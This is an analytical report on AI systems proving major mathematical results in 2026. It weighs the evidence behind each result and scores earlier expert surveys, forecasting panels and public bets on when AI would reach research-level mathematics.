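The model did surprisingly well on famous problems, apparently solving 90 of the top 500 open problems on a list that AI systems ranked by importance. That is at least 18% of those OpenAI gave it, or at least twice its overall rate, so fame is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for AI. But OpenAI may have given the model more attempts at famous problems, or left minor results on obscure ones out of the release, and either would exaggerate the difference.

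### The main results and their errors

One of the strongest results was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function that matter for prime numbers all have real parts between 0 and 1, a range called the critical strip. The hypothesis is that their real parts all equal 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in thin regions along the strip's edges, which narrow as the imaginary part grows in size. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

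A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a large number *x*. The October theorem improves the proven limit on the formula's error to roughly *x* to the power 7/8. The full hypothesis would limit the error to roughly the square root of *x*. For *x* = 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, these limits are 10²¹ and 10¹².

The partial result has a Lean proof, and an outside programmer has replicated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to misstate the result. OpenAI says the result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean the result needed far more than three hours of computing.

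Another of the model's papers extends the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1970 mathematicians established that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The 62-page paper contains a proposed proof that the same is true of solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two other new papers in the release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October.

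Because of this dependence, one mistake can invalidate several results. The sign error behind the three withdrawals invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues", as Fortnow notes. By 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems.

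The model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has been formally checked in Lean, but it is still hard to learn from. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is computationally infeasible, under standard assumptions, to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which very few can. If the conjecture is true, the best known approximate methods for many optimization problems can't be improved much.

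Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards this proof for years, read the paper on the day of the release. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), quotes her as saying that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". Related claims were scattered across the paper, and the citations were often irrelevant. She had to ask Astra to assemble a clear statement of one key step.

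The October release easily meets the second threshold and part of the third, which is autonomous authorship of papers fit for a top journal. The model found the arguments with almost no guidance, and many of the theorems would merit a top journal, but the exposition that Moshkovitz describes would not. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

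### From local smoothing to the Riemann hypothesis

On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version followed the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The theorem also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle through every direction. People had proved its three-dimensional case only in 2025. The result also reaches the second threshold, and it is especially valuable to mathematicians because one proof settled three problems they had worked on for decades.

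A month later, Alpöge used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had used a simple prompt for almost everything in its October release, but according to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge used his knowledge of number theory to steer Claude through repeated attempts. He had the result on Monday 16 November and announced it that Friday. He says he could no longer keep up with Claude towards the end.

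Alpöge tried to get Claude to write the proof for human readers, but the text ran to over 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean code. In an accompanying note, he admitted that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. The code proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions. Among other things, it limits how unevenly the primes can be spread among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

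The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said of the proof that "it basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it a great deal. Until they do, it will be hard to know whether Claude had a new idea or combined an enormous number of existing ones. This uncertainty does not affect whether the proof is correct.

Mathematicians are also reading a draft proof of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it hours after Alpöge's release, according to Williams. If the draft is right, Masullo proved the Riemann hypothesis at about the same time as a mathematician working with AI. The hypothesis would then be a poor example of a problem that only AI could solve, but solving it would still be an extraordinary achievement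 for a system that could not do research two years earlier.

On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both have *n*! terms for an *n* × *n* grid, but cancellations let a computer find the determinant in about *n*³ steps. According to the theorem, no fixed power of *n* is enough for the permanent. Both proofs have Lean versions, according to Aaronson's later post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

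OpenAI's earlier results gave little warning of this. In August its model proved that a formula for the permanent needs at least about *n*⁴/log *n* operations, and the October release included another lower bound that was only a power of *n*. Four months after the August result, AI had proved that no power of *n* is enough. The Riemann hypothesis followed the same pattern, with partial results in August and October and a full proof in November. In both cases, a forecaster who judged how close a full proof was by the strength of the best partial result would have been far too pessimistic.

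The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, on the standard infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller space into itself. A rotation of ordinary space does this because it keeps its axis, a line, in place. The problem had been open for decades. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such smaller space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers.

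### Applying Tao's cautions

Tao's cautions about announced results concern unreported failures, undisclosed costs, human guidance and earlier literature. These concerns apply to some of the year's results more than others.

| Result | Known human contribution | Check | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | the question | mathematicians, some of whom built on it | second |
| Jacobian conjecture | the question | a short calculation | second |
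| Ten results of August | the questions and help with the manuscripts | Lean | second |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | the question; the source of the method is in dispute | computer | second, if the agents found the method |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | expert direction | computer | first, and perhaps second |
| October release | the questions and almost always a single prompt | Lean for 42% | second, and part of the third |
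| Local smoothing | the question | Lean | second |
| Riemann hypothesis | expert steering through many attempts | Lean and several other checkers | second |
| VP ≠ VNP | the question | Lean | second |
| Invariant subspaces | the question and confirmation of the proof | researchers and proof checkers | second, and perhaps third |

Unreported failures matter little for judging whether AI can solve a particular problem. If Claude produces a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, its failures on other problems don't change that result. But unreported failures matter a great deal for estimating success rates. Only the October release is of much use for that, because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. Even that rate applies only to problems OpenAI chose.

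The costs of the October release and the ten August results are again well documented, since OpenAI published estimates for both. The published size of the Navier–Stokes effort at least shows that it was expensive. The cost of the Riemann proof is harder to judge, because Anthropic had not made an official announcement when Quanta Magazine first reported the proof, and any estimate would have to include Alpöge's own time and every earlier attempt.

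The Riemann proof is weak evidence of autonomous ability mainly because an expert steered the search, so nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof from a single prompt. The October results are much stronger evidence of autonomous ability, but outsiders can't fully check OpenAI's account. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

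The last caution is that a solution credited to AI may already have been published. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had found solutions that other people had already published, as eWeek recounts. This is much less likely for the famous problems of 2026, because many specialists would have known about an existing solution. A model could still have borrowed the main idea from work that it didn't cite. Poor citations in the October papers make this hard to rule out, and the dispute over Navier–Stokes is about this kind of borrowing.

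These cautions apply least to the unit distance disproof and the formally checked part of the October release. In both cases, people supplied little more than the question, and the results were new. The results on the Riemann hypothesis, local smoothing and VP ≠ VNP are greater achievements, but a forecaster should treat them as evidence of what the best systems can do, possibly with expert help and a great deal of computing. The five-page paper on invariant subspaces could become the best example of the third threshold if Anthropic shows that nobody guided the model and a top journal would accept the paper as written.

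### What mathematicians think is missing

Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the same event that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". When the conversation turned to building theories, he replied that people had made similar claims about AI's limits before, first that language models would never do mathematics, and then that models good at contests would never do research.

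By December some observers thought AI had already surpassed people at part of a mathematician's job. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the best systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Aaronson took a similar view in October, when an AI system had just reached his wife's main goal. He wrote that everyone in mathematics and theoretical computer science who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" was now in the same position.

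Aaronson nevertheless thinks that people have an important role. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the October papers could find many other uses for them, some of them practical, so he wants human understanding to stay central to mathematics. But he dismisses the objection of the Association for Human Mathematics, which condemned the release because mathematicians had not asked for the work. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that a ban would be unenforceable anyway.

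Yu Deng, another of the 2026 Fields medallists, expects people to propose theories and frameworks while AI works out technical details. As AI improves, he says, mathematicians will "redefine what are technical details". This happened before, when computers took over long calculations that once counted as research. But his forecast is hard to test, because if mathematicians reclassify whatever AI can do as a technical detail, AI will by definition do only technical details.

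A second group objects to counting theorems at all. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and says its real product is human understanding. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, draws a similar view from William Thurston. Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of dramatic theorems about structures called foliations but explained his methods poorly. Other mathematicians left the field, which soon died out.

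The events of 2026 make this objection practical as well as philosophical. In July, Tao said that mathematics was very close to having a major result that people had verified but nobody could explain. Four months later, the Riemann hypothesis fitted that description, at least for the time being. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines how mathematical progress could stall even with superhuman AI mathematicians. He offers this as a cautionary tale and expects human mathematicians to adapt.

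Collas and Bessis argue mainly about the value of theorems, so their view of what matters in mathematics is compatible with Tsimerman's view of what AI will do. Their argument would affect a forecast of ability only if AI also turned out to be bad at producing explanations that people can learn from. The October papers and the 250,000 pages on the Riemann hypothesis suggest that it was still bad at this in late 2026.

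Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in the summer that the evidence on theory building didn't yet favour either of two outcomes. Models might stop improving before they can produce truly new ideas, or more training might get them there. Later results haven't clearly changed this, because nearly all of them answer questions that people posed.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may offer an early test of whether AI can contribute useful concepts as well as theorems. Moshkovitz says that the proof relies on a "completely new bizarre code", a mathematical object that the model apparently invented for the purpose. She suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. The model's code will count as a useful concept if other researchers begin to use it in their own work, but not if they replace it with something simpler and forget it.

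## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

Before AI systems solved these problems, thousands of AI researchers and more than a thousand other people gave dates or probabilities for when it would happen. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Nearly every group expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred. The size of the error depends partly on how the organizers worded their questions and on what counts as solving a problem.

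### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the first three had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The fourth, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, and its results came out in 2026.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which covered 39 tasks between them. Respondents estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced AI companies or labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent considered only four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. In 2023, respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

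AI researchers expected a long delay between AI's success in mathematics contests and its success in research. Grace and colleagues plotted the forecasts for most tasks on a chart that ends in the mid-2030s, including winning the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. They plotted proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize Problem on a second chart that runs past 2150.

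ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the expected dates for the 32 tasks in both moved only one year earlier on average. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, the expected dates had moved later since then.

Todd reports that in December 2024 researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months later, in September 2026. If the 2024 survey kept the earlier definition of "feasible", the researchers underestimated AI progress by even more, because a problem that a company solves in September 2026 may have been feasible up to a year before.

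*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about AI. If the AI Impacts surveys had that bias, it was far too weak to make their mathematics forecasts optimistic. Grace and colleagues raise a more relevant concern, that their respondents are experts in AI research but may not be skilled at forecasting. Most of the respondents are also not mathematicians.

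### How wording and curve fitting affect the median

The year 2054 is a statistical summary that depends on choices AI Impacts made. Half the respondents to its surveys give the probability of a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-years framing. The other half name the years by which the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which is the fixed-probabilities framing.

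Respondents give later dates when asked how likely an event is by fixed years than when asked in which year it will reach fixed probabilities. In 2023 AI Impacts used both formats to ask about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, and people given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The combined answer was 24 years. AI Impacts had assigned the formats at random, so the difference comes from the wording. If the effect on the mathematics question was proportionally as large, fixed probabilities would give about 2046 and fixed years about 2067, both still decades too late.

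AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times, to each person's three answers and averages the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

The choice of curve matters most for the near future. Suppose someone's median is 30 years away. A gamma distribution with the same chance of success every year gives a probability of 1 − 2^(−3/30), or 6.7%, of success within three years. Another gamma distribution with the same median, in which the chance starts near zero and rises gradually, gives only 1.3%. Answers about the next 10, 20 and 50 years provide very little evidence about which of these is right.

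Averaging can also produce early probabilities that no respondent gave. If nine respondents give practically no chance of success within three years and the tenth gives 50%, the average is 5%. It is therefore better to ask for a three-year forecast directly than to infer one from a survey median.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists from June to October 2022, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics and tried to persuade one another.

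One question in the forecasting tournament was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models reached that level in July 2025, less than three years after the forecasting tournament, so this question is the closest available test of a three-year forecast in mathematics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

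The superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored.

Both groups also underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results, and the Brier score if each outcome counts as a yes-or-no event.

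| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The Brier scores on the Olympiad question make the two groups look more alike than they were. The experts gave gold about a 1 in 12 chance, and the superforecasters about 1 in 43. Someone deciding whether to prepare for the event might well have done so based on the experts' figure but not the superforecasters'.

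### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The second round, from 18 August to 15 September 2025, included a question on how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less. The 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so probably few were mathematicians. But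 all four groups gave similar answers, as did the 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The panel was also too cautious about benchmarks. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. Models passed that score before the end of 2025. Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027.

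Shorter horizons didn't always make forecasts more accurate. In a survey round that began on 20 April 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability would be one that takes a person 3.4 hours. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

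Williams reports that, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. If a proof that Lean accepts is enough, the Riemann hypothesis has since been solved, and that forecast was wrong too, with a Brier score of 0.81.

It's harder to say what the superforecasters should have answered. People had solved one Millennium problem in about 25 years, which implies a 1% chance for any three-month period. AI had solved one in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a 28% chance for the last three. The superforecasters' 10% was between the two, so they had clearly moved away from the human record. But a rate based on a single AI success is very uncertain, and 10% was a defensible forecast even though it turned out badly.

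### What counts as solved

The first LEAP forecast may get a much better official score than it deserves. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists would also have to agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

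Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 figure was low because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. None did, so the official answer for 2027 will be no, even though AI has since solved Navier–Stokes and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The table scores the median expert both ways.

| Deadline | Forecast | Score if a proof is enough | Score under Clay's rules |
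|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.64 if Clay decides in time, otherwise 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 if Clay decides in time, otherwise 0.36 |

The 2030 result is still uncertain. A journal would have to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and Clay would have to decide quickly, though it took more than seven years over the Poincaré conjecture. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), nobody had claimed a prize for the new solutions as of 3 December 2026, and OpenAI had said it wouldn't seek one. That need not prevent recognition, since Clay recognised Perelman's proof even though he turned down the prize.

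It isn't clear which question the panelists were answering. Anyone who knew the two-year rule should have given close to zero for 2027, so the experts who gave 10% or more had probably either missed the rule or chosen to forecast the mathematics. In that case the 0.81 is the fairer score. The 2030 forecasts mix the two kinds. Mayland suspects that the rules kept some people's probabilities low, and LEAP reports that forecasters who gave low probabilities also tended to read "substantially assist" more strictly. The median of 20% is therefore not an exact measure of how likely the panel thought an AI proof was.

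Another LEAP question caused confusion because it asked panelists to predict what the panel would later judge to be true. The Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported the answers, then corrected its report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Which reasons held up

The table lists the main reasons LEAP's panelists gave for their forecasts on the Millennium question, with an assessment of each as of December 2026.

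| Reason | Forecasts it supported | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's head expected a solution soon | high | right problem, different company |
| Olympiad and FrontierMath scores were rising fast | high | held up |
| Mathematics is easy to verify and clearly structured | high | held up |
| Better language models with tools such as Lean would be enough | high | held up |
| People had solved only one problem in 25 years | low | misleading |
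| AI could not produce deep new concepts | low | did not prevent proofs |
| Training might not take models beyond human experts | low | wrong about proving theorems |
| Clay waits at least two years | low | correct for 2027 |

The first reason separated the two sides most clearly. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. High forecasters often treated his statement as strong evidence, while low forecasters mostly didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems.

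Hassabis was off by about two months and named the wrong company, whereas the Clay president's view was out of date within 15 months. Hassabis had a commercial reason to exaggerate, but he also knew about work that outsiders couldn't see. Mayland said the biggest factor in his own forecast was how seriously to take Hassabis. His 40% for 2030 was about twice the median of either group.

The historical record was a poor guide however people used it. One solution in 25 years implies an 18% chance of another within five years. Mayland preferred to count from when mathematicians first posed the problems, about a century ago on average, which lowers the figure to 5%. The panel's 20% for 2030 is barely above the first figure, even though the point of the question was that AI had begun working on the problems. The delay at Clay may explain part of this, but many panelists probably gave the human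 record too much weight.

The doubts about creativity were more reasonable. One specialist wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but that top mathematicians would find these results very easy. This was a fair description of AI in September 2025. It was a weak basis for a forecast about 2030, because it assumed that models would still be limited to easy results and that hard problems could not be solved by combining known techniques in long or unfamiliar ways. It is unclear whether the Riemann proof needed a deep new concept, and the specialist could still turn out to be right about theory building.

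A few panelists with low forecasts made a more technical argument. One doubted that people could create suitable training problems beyond the level of human experts. Lean removes much of this difficulty for proofs, but not for choosing questions or inventing definitions.

### Why superforecasters did no better than experts

Across the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

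Superforecasters were less accurate than experts on AI but more accurate on the climate technologies that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights. For 2024, experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change in every technology, which made them more accurate where progress was slow and less accurate where it was fast.

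This habit is understandable in people who earned their reputations on geopolitical questions, where things often stay as they are. It also worked well in much of the tournament. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. Progress in AI mathematics was fast and uneven, so a good record on such questions helped little in forecasting it.

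Combined forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but they still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Combining works best when people's errors differ. On the Millennium question, experts, superforecasters and the public had similar medians, so averaging the groups would not have removed their shared error.

Superforecasters may also have lacked information. They are good at reading rules closely, as Mayland's 2% for 2027 shows, but they can't learn from the rules what a model can prove. Mayland noted that a panelist who had never seen Hassabis's statement would approach the question very differently. People who follow AI closely have sometimes done better. The respondents to a survey about progress during 2025 were, roughly speaking, "junior AI professionals" who expected human-level AI by 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI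 progress?* found that their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. However, they were forecasting only one year ahead, so their success can't be attributed to expertise alone.

By spring 2026 the superforecasters had caught up with the experts. Between summer 2025 and April and May 2026, their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale, rose by 0.39, compared with 0.20 for experts. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Superforecasters may therefore no longer be the more sceptical group in forecasts for 2029.

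### How few separate tests there are

The tournament's four AI questions look like strong evidence that experts forecast AI better than superforecasters do. On each question, experts gave the observed outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they count as fewer than four independent results. The average of *n* results with an average correlation of *r* is about as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. For four questions and a guessed correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. The evidence then favours the experts by perhaps 3 or 4 to 1. This is a modest reason to prefer experts on AI, and one surprising slowdown could cancel it.

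The 2054 median and the LEAP forecasts provide less evidence than they seem to, because they mostly share the same mistake about how fast AI would improve. Having thousands of respondents makes the estimate of what researchers believed more precise, but it doesn't provide more outcomes to test those beliefs against.

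## Public predictions, bets and prediction markets

Surveys record what a group expected but rarely why. People who make predictions under their own names usually explain them, so readers can check their reasons as well as their dates. Some also bet on their predictions, which forces both sides to agree on what would count as correct.

### Szegedy's comparison with chess and Go

In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy observed that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He remembers taking this as a joke, since there were only two data points, but recorded it in *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021) as a prediction that computers would "beat us in finding and proving new theorems by 2030".

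Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so another gap of 19 years would end in 2035, not 2030. Szegedy's paper also gave a mechanism, autoformalization, in which a language model is trained to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a language a proof assistant can check. Yang-Hui He says this began to work in earnest in 2026 and was one of the main reasons for that year's fast progress. This makes autoformalization a better reason to credit Szegedy than the comparison with games.

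Yang-Hui He now calls Szegedy's date conservative. That seems right for proving theorems, but the prediction is still open if "finding" theorems includes deciding which statements are worth proving.

The same 2021 paper reports a more modest forecast by Kevin Buzzard and Thomas Hales, who expected computers to formalize and automatically prove all undergraduate and early doctoral theorems by the end of the decade. Proving all of them is demanding, but AI systems are now proving much harder theorems, so Buzzard and Hales were probably too cautious.

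### The Christiano–Yudkowsky disagreement

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research AI risk, looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed. They chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, and staked only their reputations on the answer. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%.

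Christiano thought the hardest Olympiad problems looked very hard for machines, and put the chance of an AI solving the hardest one at 4%. He thought a gold medal was more likely, because in some years solving four problems is enough, and AI would have four chances at an easy year. He admitted that he was relying on intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky gave even less of an argument, and said he would have to look into the question before naming a more exact number.

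Yudkowsky and Christiano measured the stakes in bits. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, because he had given it twice the probability Christiano had. If it didn't, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both had thought gold unlikely.

AI won gold in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that the answer was yes. If the forecasts are taken as exactly 8% and 16%, the Brier scores are 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky clearly did better, but both scores are poor. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was good, since the systems that won gold did not solve problem 6.

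Some commenters on the post came closer. One, who had won an Olympiad silver medal and served on the jury of a harder contest, thought a program with special solvers for geometry and certain equations might score 35 points in a favourable year. Models did score 35 in 2025, but without such solvers. A related question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, stood at 58% until one commenter bet it down to 40%, and even 40% would have scored 0.36.

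That commenter also noted that bets in long-term markets tie up traders' money for years. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a share that is certain to pay $1 in four years is worth 82 cents today. Traders therefore have little reason to correct a price that is moderately wrong about a distant event.

### Tao's expectation for 2026

In June 2023, Tao wrote in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* that he expected the AI of 2026, "when used properly", to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". His forecast was conditional on developers combining language models with proof checkers, internet search and algebra software.

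His evidence came from using GPT-4. Given the first few pages of a new paper, it produced half a dozen questions that an expert might ask at a talk. Its proofs were often nonsense when he read them line by line, but even these tended to mention relevant concepts, and an expert could sometimes turn them into correct arguments. A model that suggests good ideas but can't tell which ones work becomes far more useful when paired with a tool that checks them.

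A month earlier, *Accepted proofs* (2023) was more sceptical of Google DeepMind's systems. One of them, AlphaTensor, had improved on known results in about 20 cases, but never by more than 5% and without suggesting any new general theorem. The paper found no indication yet that such algorithms would lead to new, deep theorems, which was accurate in 2023. Tao was just as frank about current failures, but he also considered what would happen when developers combined the existing pieces.

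Tao's 2023 prediction that AI, "when used properly", would be a "trustworthy" mathematical "co-author" by 2026 was largely right. By then, AI systems could solve open problems from a single prompt, which is more than "co-author" suggests, but "trustworthy" was too generous because their papers had poor citations and arguments that experts couldn't follow. The forecast can't be scored, since Tao gave no probability and many failures could be blamed on improper use. It is still the most useful of these early predictions, because a mathematician who planned around it in 2023 would have prepared for roughly the right thing.

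### The Litt–Besiroglu bet

On 9 March 2025 Daniel Litt started a social media thread mocking predictions that AI would soon be better than people at everything. In the discussion that followed, he said that models would probably do high-quality mathematical research in the next couple of decades. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought it would happen sooner and proposed a bet. According to Be Giant, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750.

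At those odds, Besiroglu would break even on average with a 25% chance of winning, since 0.25 × $750 equals 0.75 × $250. Litt was in effect claiming that the probability was below 25%. He thought AI would quite likely be involved in a top paper by 2030, but thought it "quite unlikely that it will be able to produce one on its own".

Besiroglu set out the terms on Manifold, in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025). They were unusually detailed:

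- The best models of March 2030 must be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025.
- They must do new research autonomously, with no detailed mathematical guidance.
- Each paper may use up to $100,000 of computing, with no adjustment for inflation.
- The models must be able to do it repeatedly, although one exceptional result, such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would be enough.
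- Litt decides who has won.

Litt explained in the comments that the bet stood in for the larger question of whether the best models would be better than top mathematicians at research. He wasn't sure what to do if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory and not in others. Since he was judging his own bet, he said he would lean towards Besiroglu in unclear cases.

Litt changed his mind in February 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as saying, "I now expect to lose this bet". He explained that he had misjudged what existing models could do, let alone future ones. He still saw no clear evidence that a model could invent a concept as important as a scheme (a basic object of modern algebraic geometry), but he doubted that any part of research was permanently out of reach.

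Litt conceded in early August, less than 18 months into a five-year bet. OpenAI had just published its ten results, and he now expected AI to meet the terms very soon. It had not yet done so. No AI-generated paper had appeared in the *Annals*, and ten results in various fields didn't show that a model could repeatedly write outstanding papers in number theory. Litt later explained that models had turned out to be able to make up for some of the human skills they lacked.

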